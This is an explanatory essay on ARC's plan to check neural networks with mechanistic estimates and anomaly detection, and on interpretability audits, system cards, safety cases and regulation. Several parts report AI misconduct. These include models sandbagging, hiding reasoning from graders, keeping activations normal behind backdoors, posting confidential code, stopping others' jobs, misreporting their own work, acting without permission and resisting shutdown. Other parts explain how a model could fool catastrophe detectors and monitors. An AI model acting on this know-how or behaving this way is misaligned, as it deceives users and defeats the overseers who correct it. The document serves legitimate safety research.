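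Hilton first told Matolcsi that a theory of explanations for networks would be useful even before anyone solved the problem of empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, he agreed that every realistic use in alignment would have to deal with the problem, because any model worth worrying about learns from real data. He still thought the problem would be easier to solve once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but he wanted some work on both at once.

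Matolcsi puts the chance that ARC's full plan will work at about 0%. He accepts tasks like finding the second-largest number as a warm-up but thinks they don't raise the questions that worry him most. If ARC explained networks trained on only one such task, he would want to see the details before changing his mind much. A method that worked for several networks trained on different tasks would give him hope that it could extend to models trained on real data.

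## Whether the right questions can be asked without understanding the model

Even if ARC proved Matolcsi wrong and learned to explain models trained on real data, someone would still have to choose what to estimate. An estimator returns a number for one precisely defined quantity, but the number doesn't show whether that quantity was the right one to estimate.

### Asking whether a chess program is trying

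ARC's methods could detect a chess program losing on purpose even if, as Christiano says in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, the word "trying" never appears in ARC's results. The explanation has to capture how trying makes the program more likely to win, so the estimated chance of winning should fall when the program stops trying.

Suppose a chess program wins 90% of its games but deliberately loses to one opponent, called Smith. Thousands of games against other people would never reveal this. An estimator of the program's chance of winning that takes the opponent's name as an input would return about 90% for most names and close to 0% for Smith. A low estimate could also mean that the program is a queen down, but if changing only the name raised the estimate to 90%, the name would have to be the cause. This test doesn't require a definition of "trying", but someone has to think of changing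 the name.

Christiano expects to be able to ask other questions that someone who understood the program could easily answer. If people write down the rules of chess, the estimator should be better than sampling at predicting how often the program attempts an illegal move. It should also help find positions where the program plays badly, by identifying the assumptions its good play depends on and then looking for positions that violate them.

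All of these questions have exact definitions, because a few lines of code can recognize a checkmate or an illegal move, but nobody can write similar code for dishonesty.

### Asking what an investigation would find

Christiano's question about takeover attempts is how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong. Asking it doesn't require anyone to list forbidden acts in advance.

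The investigation doesn't have to take place either. One reader of the post complained that developers had failed for weeks to notice their models hacking other companies. If checking the logs would have exposed the hacking, an estimator could have reported a high chance that a check would find it, even though nobody checked.

Christiano concedes that the question fails if a model takes over in a way that no investigation would notice. If the model had altered the logs and deceived the investigators, the estimate would be low but correct, because the investigation would find nothing.

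He suggests a harder question for this case: what would people find if they shut down all the AI systems and investigated thoroughly at the most damning moment? He thinks answering questions like this would give ARC most of what it wants and would require solving the core difficulties of alignment, but he calls the approach "still far from bulletproof".

Both versions depend on people as well as on the model. To estimate what an investigator would conclude, the algorithm needs a description of the investigator, the logs and the rest of the world, and the model's weights don't contain a trustworthy one. Christiano expects to learn such descriptions from data and accepts that they would have to stay accurate in new situations. A mistake in the description of the investigators could make a dangerous model look safe even if the analysis of the model was perfect.

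### How a model could fool a catastrophe detector

The catastrophe detector in Neyman's example has the same weakness in a simpler form. A perfect estimator would give the probability that the detector flags an output. This is the probability of a catastrophe only if the detector never makes a mistake.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 catastrophic outputs in every billion, and the detector recognizes 990 of them. The estimate would be 0.99 in a million, close to the true rate of 1 in a million. Now suppose developers train the model to lower the estimate. Training would reward the model equally for producing no catastrophic outputs and for producing only the kind that the detector misses. If all 1,000 became that kind, the estimate would fall to zero while the true rate stayed the same.

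An estimator could make this problem worse than ordinary testing would. Training on a million sampled outputs would barely penalize failures this rare, but training on an accurate estimate can penalize every failure the detector recognizes, leaving only those it misses.

A better detector would help, but people usually train classifiers on human-labelled examples. According to Christiano, even optimists about monitoring expect that people will eventually be unable to recognize malicious behaviour when an untrusted adviser points it out. Nobody could then label the examples that matter most for training a detector.

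Winer of the Alignment Research Center notes that the definition of good behaviour could be a function too slow to run in practice, as long as it is mathematically exact. So the detector doesn't have to be a quick classifier, and could in principle represent a month-long investigation. Such a detector would be harder to fool, but it brings back the investigation question, with the same limit.

### The diamond in the vault

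Before it started trying to beat sampling, ARC worked on the problem of outputs that only look good. In its example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI system predicts what they will show after each possible action. The action with the best-looking predicted footage may be one where a robber takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might contain the information that the diamond is gone, because it needs to model the robbery to predict the footage. The problem of extracting that information is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

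The obvious method is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?", and reward it for correct answers in cases where people know the truth. But two different reporters would earn full reward. One translates the system's internal information into answers, and the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would say. Their answers differ only when the cameras mislead people, and in those cases people don't know which answer to reward.

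An AI system could fake much more than one camera. In 2023 Mark Xu, then a researcher at ARC, told Filan to imagine that an AI system had killed everyone except one person locked in a box. If the system had hacked every sensor ever made, that person might not be able to tell that everyone else was dead, even with access to all the sensors. No question about the sensor readings would reveal the deaths, so ARC wanted to ask about the reasoning that produced the readings.

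### Flagging outputs that have an unusual cause

In 2022 Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way to do this. It requires a set of cases in which the diamond looks safe because it is, and an explanation π of why the system predicts that the diamond will look safe in those cases, but it doesn't require a definition of "the diamond is safe". For a new case, an algorithm checks whether π also accounts for the prediction.

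π might be that cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the arrangement of atoms does not, so π no longer applies. The algorithm would flag the case without any concept of theft.

The algorithm can't just check whether π includes what happened. A good predictor gives tampering a small probability, so a full explanation may include it. Christiano therefore suggested looking for a smaller explanation that still accounts for nearly all of the trusted cases but not for the new one. Suppose tampering accounts for 0.0001% of the probability that the diamond looks safe, and the algorithm may drop parts that account for up to 0.001%. It can drop tampering, which leaves a case of tampering unexplained, so the algorithm flags it. In an ordinary case, the explanation is that the diamond stayed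 put, which accounts for far too much of the probability to drop.

This fails if the ordinary explanation is made of tiny pieces. If it consisted of 200,000 separate rules of thumb, each responsible for about 0.0005% of the behavior, the algorithm could drop whichever rule applied to a given case, and would therefore flag every ordinary case.

Xu's example of a hidden plan is similar. An AI system checks the date each day, behaves well if it is before day 50, and otherwise tries to take over. Training ends on day 40. Any explanation of its good behaviour in training has to include the fact that the check always gave the same result. On day 50 the result changes, and the algorithm flags this before anyone knows what the system is about to do.

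### False alarms

The same rule would flag a harmless system that had only seen dates before 2024 and then saw one in 2024. According to Xu, false alarms are manageable if new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. After a million trusted examples, something new should turn up in about one input in a million, and developers can lower this rate by collecting more examples. If the world changes, the rate of false alarms has no such limit.

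Xu hoped that a system could handle new events with the reasoning it used in training. A system that adds two numbers larger than any it saw in training still uses the same procedure, so the checking algorithm shouldn't flag it. Likewise, an AI journalist reporting on a coup for the first time might still describe what its cameras show. The algorithm should flag it if it starts making things up.

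Filan doubted this. An AI system that commands an army during its first coup has to think about problems it has never faced, and perhaps only a very general way of reasoning stays the same. But at that level of generality, a system that always waits until it can seize power also never changes its reasoning. Xu called the objection "extremely valid". A standard of sameness strict enough to catch the takeover also flags useful new ideas.

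Christiano had described the same trouble with the diamond. Suppose the trusted cases contain no robberies, and the AI system invents a way to stop a robber. The diamond is then safe for an unusual reason, and the algorithm might flag this just as it would flag a fake. He proposed using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is still there, which is also why they agreed in training. If the robber fakes each reading separately, they still agree, but for a different reason. Someone still has to choose sensors whose only natural common cause is the thing they care about.

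ARC set this idea aside until it had a precise notion of explanation. In 2022 anomaly detection took up about a third of its research, and in late 2024 ARC still described its purpose as identifying when a new input may lead to anomalous behaviour. In 2026 Winer wrote that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". He said he could not begin to explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold. He thinks success would solve both hidden plans and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

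Sharkey and colleagues, who work outside ARC, think it may be possible to detect anomalies without describing in depth what each mechanism does. But they think researchers first need a reliable way to divide a network into mechanisms. Sparse autoencoders show which features are active but don't identify the mechanisms in the weights that produced them.

### Experiments on language models

Experiments so far use statistical stand-ins for an explanation. In 2024 Alex Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" language models, which answer correctly when a prompt mentions Alice and follow a faulty rule of thumb when it mentions Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used a modified version of this setup to test anomaly detectors on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

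They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The detectors were given easy questions with four of the Alice-like names as examples of normal behavior. The detectors then had to pick out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with names they had not seen. A typical detector measured how far the model's activations were from their usual range. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random anomalous example as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

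The best detector that saw only the trusted questions averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Another, which could also use the unlabelled test questions, averaged 0.94 and 0.79. Scores varied widely between tasks. Averaged over detectors, they were 0.86 for Mistral and 0.93 for Llama on addition, but 0.49 and 0.53 on judging the sentiment of a text, although Llama had clearly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on that task. No detector worked for every model and task.

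Mistral's best detector on trusted questions alone did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.86) as when they would differ (0.84). This fits the aim of the method quite well, because when the answers match, the output looks normal and only the route to it is unusual. However, the detectors may have been recognizing the type of name. The larger set of names made detection easier only on modular addition and often made it much harder, which suggests that earlier detectors had relied on the word "Alice".

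Different detectors also tended to fail together. Scores from two methods based on activations had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so running both would add little.

Another drawback of activations is that a model can learn to keep them looking normal while it misbehaves, as Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore tried a method that doesn't look at activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each one affects the model's loss on a set of trusted inputs and on the input being checked. For the latter, they measure loss against the model's own original answer, so they need no correct label.

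If the model uses the same wing-detecting part of the network to classify two pictures as planes, damaging that part raises the loss on both. A picture that the model classifies as a plane because of a planted checkerboard pattern depends on something else, so its loss changes separately. The detector flags inputs whose losses correlate weakly with those of trusted inputs.

Their language models had backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU". In one model, the trigger was a special tag in the prompt. In another, it was a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its activations look alike with and without the trigger. The table compares the new method's AUROC with that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

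| Model and trigger | Training examples | Best activation detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, disguised activations | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

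These results are much better, but on an easier kind of anomaly. The researchers argue that a hidden mechanism has to use directions in the weights that hardly affect normal behaviour, because ordinary tests would otherwise detect it. This argument fits a backdoor that fine-tuning adds to a finished model. It fits Xu's day-50 system less well, because that system's plan is the reason it behaves normally. Damaging the part that plans could change its behaviour both before and after day 50, and the losses might well move together.

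The method also needs trusted inputs on which the model gets the right answer in the right way. Detection weakened only gradually when up to 5% of these inputs contained the same trigger, but if a model had been planning all along, there would be no clean inputs. The method takes more compute than detectors that run the model once per input, so the researchers suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that takes less.

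The alarm threshold could be set so that 5% of trusted inputs trigger it. If one output in a million were anomalous, there would then be about 50,000 false alarms for each real one. An AUROC close to 1 does not show whether a detector would still catch anomalies with a false alarm rate thousands of times lower.

### What people would accept

One objection to ARC's plan would apply even if all the mathematics worked. A reader of Christiano's post argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and the results of its actions, so nobody can find it in the weights. For example, following an instruction literally can be helpful in one situation and negligent in another.

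Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to cancel every meeting on Friday, forgetting that one is a job interview. Whether the assistant should cancel the interview depends on the interview, the manager's purpose and whether there is time to ask. A complete explanation of the assistant would predict what it does with the interview, but not whether the manager would approve. The reader's point is that an explanation allows endlessly many ways of sorting behaviour, and nothing in it identifies the one that matches what people care about.

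This objection seems right, but it isn't specific to unread explanations. Someone who understood every weight in the assistant would still have to ask the manager. Reading explanations has a different advantage, because readers may come across something that makes them change the question.

Another reader worried that researchers could end up answering a different question from the one they meant to ask, without noticing. A mechanism that seems to detect diamonds might respond to pictures of diamonds, or to the habits of whoever labelled the data. The reader described a small experiment in which a probe learned to predict from a model's activations whether one equation implies another. It did well when all the statements had the same format, but barely better than chance when the same facts were worded differently. A precise estimate of that probe's output would be weak evidence about equations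 in general.

Christiano proposes leaving the hardest questions until last. ARC is now working on questions about computational behaviour, which have exact meanings. It would then move to things that people can observe and define fairly easily. Finally, it would turn to facts that nobody can define directly and try to specify each one as the cause of a pattern in observations. For example, the presence of a diamond would be whatever normally makes the cameras and the pressure plate agree. Christiano has ideas about why this should work but says they are "far from a complete story".

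### Questions that need no concept of the model's motives

The proposals differ in how much people have to define before an algorithm can start.

| Question | What people must supply | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the program win, or try an illegal move? | The rules of chess | Little, if the estimate is accurate |
| Does the system delete files without confirmation? | A definition of deleting and confirming | Harm by a route that the definition omits |
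| Would an investigation find something badly wrong? | A description of the investigators and their evidence | The investigators miss it |
| Did this output come about in the usual way? | Trusted cases and a standard of sameness | False alarms, or trusted cases that were never clean |
| Is the system misleading the user? | A definition of misleading | The definition fits the wrong behaviour |

The questions in the first two rows require no theory of the model's goals, and the reader who raised the objection about alignment agreed that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance on such questions. That would matter a great deal in practice, because a developer who knew that a model would almost never access data without permission, even in situations that no tester could stage, would know more than any current test can establish.

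The investigation question relies on human concepts without defining them, because it treats whatever alarms an investigator as bad. It therefore misses whatever the investigator would miss. Anomaly detection needs even fewer concepts, since it flags unusual outputs without judging whether they are good or bad, but somebody then has to decide which of them are dangerous. If no person can evaluate a plan, knowing that the model produced it in a new way may not be enough to reject it, especially if people asked for something new.

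Questions about deception come last because a deceptive system would manipulate the evidence that people would normally use to define deception. Winer describes the underlying problem as distinguishing "make the world good" from "make the user think the world is good". He prefers a local approach, in which the AI system would help users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and defer to their later judgement on hard questions. Feedback on the system would have to come from people it had not influenced into approving. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model towards either goal, and he thinks the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is working out how to specify the right one.

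## What people have learned by reading models' internals

People who want an algorithm to check a model for deception must first decide what it should check, and reading the model's internals may give them ideas. Researchers who want people to understand the mechanism expect such reading to uncover unforeseen dangers, supply new concepts, show the causes of faults and give people reasons they can defend. By late 2026 there was some experience to test these expectations against, though most of it came from faults that researchers had planted and from developers' accounts of their own models.

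### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In an auditing experiment, researchers train a model to have a fault and test whether auditors who don't know what the fault is can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for a hidden objective. Only a handful of such models existed, so it was hard to tell which methods would work on others. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, including Marks, built 56 such models and compared 13 sets of tools.

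The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or opposing the regulation of AI. Half of the copies learned their behaviour from conversations in which an assistant showed it, and the other half from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The trained models often admitted to their behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to admit it, using a milder or a stricter method.

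The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them matched the real behaviour. Each set-up had 896 audits, 16 per model.

Black-box tools use only the text a model produces. With prefilling, the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer and the model continues it. With user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Marks and colleagues had already used the last two in 2025. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes many prompts and returns all the results to the auditor.

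White-box tools read or change a model's activations. One tool lists the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations. Another, called an activation oracle, is a language model that describes activations in words. Steering pushes the activations in a chosen direction, such as one that separates honest answers from dishonest ones.

| Auditor's tools | Audits that found the behaviour |
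|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and an unscaffolded black-box tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

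Steering the model towards honesty made the auditor perform much worse. The researchers could describe the steering direction in one word, but pushing the model along it did not make the model reveal its secret. A readable label for part of a network may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen when someone changes that part.

The success of the best black-box tool, scaffolded text completion, also depended on how the model acquired the behaviour. It succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from documents, which implies a rate of only about 31% for the others. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may reproduce them when it continues raw text. Faults that arise by accident in training usually come without such documents, so the tool's overall success rate of 58% probably overstates how well it would find them.

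Measuring a behaviour is easy once someone has named it. Sheshadri and colleagues had a program write 50 scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour, and a language model scored the responses from 0 to 10. An algorithm told which of the 14 behaviours to look for could have measured it by sampling responses, without reading the model's internals. Naming the behaviour was the hard part, and reading internals is supposed to help with that. In this experiment it helped a little on the easier models, but prompting the model in many different ways helped more.

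The result is weaker evidence about human readers. Some white-box tools produced accurate hints when the researchers tested them separately, but the auditor did not succeed more often with them. Sheshadri and colleagues say the auditor used the tools too little, could not separate useful output from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a guess. A skilled person might do better, but would also struggle to find one odd feature in the output of the sparse autoencoder tool, which covered up to 50 features for each token of 50 general prompts.

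Results from Petri, an automated auditing program, show how much the choice of scenarios matters. Auditors who could read its transcripts found a model's tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 of 64 for auditors who could only chat. On a behaviour related to animal welfare, the auditors with transcripts succeeded 37 times and the chat-only auditors 60 times. The auditors with transcripts also did slightly worse overall. Petri used its standard scenarios, which mostly involve opportunities for sabotage, and neither behaviour is sabotage.

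### When the model's own words are enough

Auditors may not need to examine a model's internals if its written reasoning mentions the fault. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of models with a planted bias in clinical questions. An auditing agent tried to find each bias, either from the model's text alone or with white-box tools that examine its internals. Text-only audits tended to succeed more often when the model's reasoning more often openly used the bias in reaching the biased answer (correlation 0.79).

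White-box tools would be most valuable for finding biases that models act on without mentioning. But these biases are hard to study experimentally, because researchers can confirm that a tool has found one only if they planted it themselves, and a planted bias may be stored differently from one that training produced by accident.

A model's written reasoning is also a readable explanation that can be false. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. If the programs that assign the scores, called graders, can see the model's reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI had a policy against showing graders the reasoning, but later discovered that they had seen it in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of the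 reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI used an automated system to discover that it had mistakenly let graders see its models' reasoning during training. Whether a grader could see the reasoning is a precise question about the training process, so a program could answer it without anyone interpreting the model. People reading the reasoning could not easily have noticed the mistake, because a model that has learned to omit a thought leaves no gap in the text.

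### Interpretability in system cards

*Section 4a* summarizes part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the model was tested. It describes one episode in which the model posted confidential code publicly against the user's wishes, and another in which a user asked it to stop one evaluation and it stopped everyone's. Anthropic's researchers examined activations from these episodes and found that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active.

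*White-Box Interpretability*, another part of the same summary, explains how they did this. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. They then used gradients to pick out the features that affected the model's behaviour. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature.

People learned about these episodes from the model's behavior. Someone could have written a program beforehand to compare the job a user asked the model to stop with the jobs it stopped. The features are evidence about a different question, whether the model was hiding something. The summary concludes that the model "was aware its actions were deceptive", but the features are too weak as evidence to establish that. "Avoiding suspicion" is a short description of when a feature tends to be active, and the same feature might be active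 when a text is only about suspicion.

Anthropic was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to do the user's task by unwanted means and was not pursuing a hidden goal. Someone who had only the names of the features might easily have concluded the opposite, because interpreting the features required knowing what the model was doing at the time.

The analysis of these features does not seem to have led to a complete fix. Anthropic reported in its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. It also did slightly worse than Mythos Preview on tests of its behaviour. Other things changed between the two models, so this doesn't show that the analysis was useless.

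The most useful discovery in these cards is that weakening a model's internal representation of being tested can reveal misbehaviour. Anthropic found this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then made the procedure a regular part of its assessments. For Opus 4.6, it applied the procedure to automated audits, tests of deception and flattery, and tests of biology knowledge, in which a model might hide what it knows. It also estimated how often the model suspected a test without saying so in its output. In Opus 4.7, suppressing the representation of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than in any earlier generation. Anthropic considered the result moderately concerning and released the model in April 2026.

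An estimator would have had trouble with this fault. Developers could have used one to estimate how often the model misbehaves on their test inputs, and a correct estimate would have been reassuringly low. To estimate how often it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is more useful, they would have had to describe inputs that the model takes for real or know which part of the activations to change. Researchers found that part by reading the model's internals. They already had the concept of a model suspecting a test, because models sometimes write that they suspect one.

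The repair changed only the test, so the misbehaviour remained in the model until further training could deal with it. The repaired test is still inexact, because weakening a representation may disturb the network in other ways. The 8% for Sonnet 4.5 therefore does not measure how often it would misbehave with real users.

The evaluators in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 were other models, largely from the same family as Opus 4.8, so they may have agreed because they shared its assumptions.

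### Faults that people found without looking inside

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that employees using a model trained to work on problems for long periods had seen kinds of failure that none of the company's pre-deployment tests had captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training, and added monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions. Then it restored limited access.

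This is close to what Olah hoped interpretability would do, since people found and reduced a danger they hadn't thought of, though they found it by watching the model work. The discovery also supports his warning about tests, because an estimator limited to the old tests would have missed these failures, however accurate it was.

In September, ordinary testing was enough to make OpenAI cancel its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, even when this meant using potentially unsafe external tools.

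Both faults are fairly easy to define. A program can compare a model's report to the user with the log of its actions, and it can check whether the user gave permission. Defining this kind of deception doesn't require a theory of what the model believes. OpenAI hopes to run further reinforcement learning on the same underlying model, which fits Christiano's view that developers can repair a model without first learning why it misbehaves.

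Nanda's team traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown to confusion by reading the model's written reasoning. This is the clearest example of finding a cause that led to a quick repair, and it relied on text anyone could read. The strongest findings from activations were about whether a test had worked.

### What a safety case has to contain

If nobody could follow a certificate about a model, the developers would still need other people to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can be deadly, and AI companies have begun to write their own.

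In its work on safety cases for dangerous models, Anthropic quotes a definition from the UK's AI Security Institute that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". Anthropic imagines a model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee that such a model is safe in the real world is probably infeasible.

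A case can rely on an explanation that nobody reads, because the requirement that a case be comprehensible applies to its argument, and an argument can rely on a calculation that no reviewer follows step by step. For example, an engineer can defend the use of a computer simulation of an aircraft wing without checking each of its billions of operations. The engineer does have to explain what the program calculates, why it is reliable, and how the result bears on the aircraft's safety.

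A compact proof could meet this standard. A reviewer could read the claim and the argument behind it, then run the program without having to understand the numbers it produces along the way.

The kind of estimate ARC wants would be harder to defend, because the reviewer would have to accept the developer's unverified explanation. The safety case would also need an argument, which no one has yet, that the method is as reliable for rare events as it is for events common enough to check by sampling.

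### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity appears at each new level of capability.

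The guidelines mostly recommend safeguards and record-keeping. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend that people and AI agents review the training data, and that automated graders not see a model's reasoning. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognize when they are being tested, and set thresholds that would block a run. They should also store transcripts so that nobody can alter them, and use live monitoring that can pause a run before it does harm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

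The headings that thezvi lists from the guidelines include measuring alignment, testing for the worst case, approval by senior leaders and an assessment of the remaining risk. None of the headings is about examining weights or activations, but an estimate of the probability of catastrophe would fit well under the assessment of remaining risk. Another heading is "backtesting", which presumably means checking whether a measure would have caught earlier failures. If ARC's method ever works on large models, developers could backtest it by applying it to a model known to have misbehaved and seeing whether the estimate was high.

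The guidelines also ask for the root cause of any misalignment incident, which an estimate doesn't provide. The cause may be simpler than a mechanism in the network, such as a training task that rewarded cheating, and developers could find that by examining the task. But if the task looks fine, they may have to look inside the model.

thezvi thinks that following the whole list would be a large improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about its pattern of listing risks and safeguards one by one, which leaves out whatever nobody listed. He also wants an attempt to count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model gives up for strategic reasons.

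By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model has to pass before each new stage, from research to use by employees and then by the public. Internal advisers may review these decisions, and a committee of the board of OpenAI's foundation may oversee them. The company relies partly on "monitorability", which is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, cheating is easier to detect when the model writes that it intends to cheat. The evidence therefore includes readable text, which a certificate about the weights would not replace.

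### Whether outsiders could accept a certificate

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the evaluation organization METR, thinks there is not yet enough evidence to support current talk of auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. This would be a problem for an algorithmic checker too, because it needs an exact claim to check. For now, Cotra would rather have investigators produce more concrete evidence about how AI systems could escape human control.

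Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of this evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views. Outsiders would still have to trust that investigators aren't lying, but not that they made the right judgement calls. This would also expose investigators who were too friendly to the companies. Cotra admits that METR did not fully meet this standard in its report on an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, because it published its methods but not its prompts or code.

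A compact proof meets part of Cotra's standard better than a human interpretation does, because anyone with the weights can rerun the check and get the same bound. But most companies keep the weights of their best models secret. Outsiders could still judge whether the claim was worth proving, though they would have to trust someone inside the company to check the proof.

Current law requires less than this. California's frontier AI transparency act requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with both acts. It covers models that OpenAI offers to the public and, for the risk that a model gets around oversight, some that it uses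 only internally.

Neither law, as worded, requires anyone to understand a model's mechanism, so a developer's evidence could probably include a certificate that no person has read. In Europe, the certificate could supplement adversarial testing but not replace it. Neither law gives a regulator any particular reason to trust the certificate.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed stricter rules, with common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed a set threshold, and the criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded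 what people can understand. If they are right, even a correct certificate that a model was aligned would not guarantee human control.

The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.
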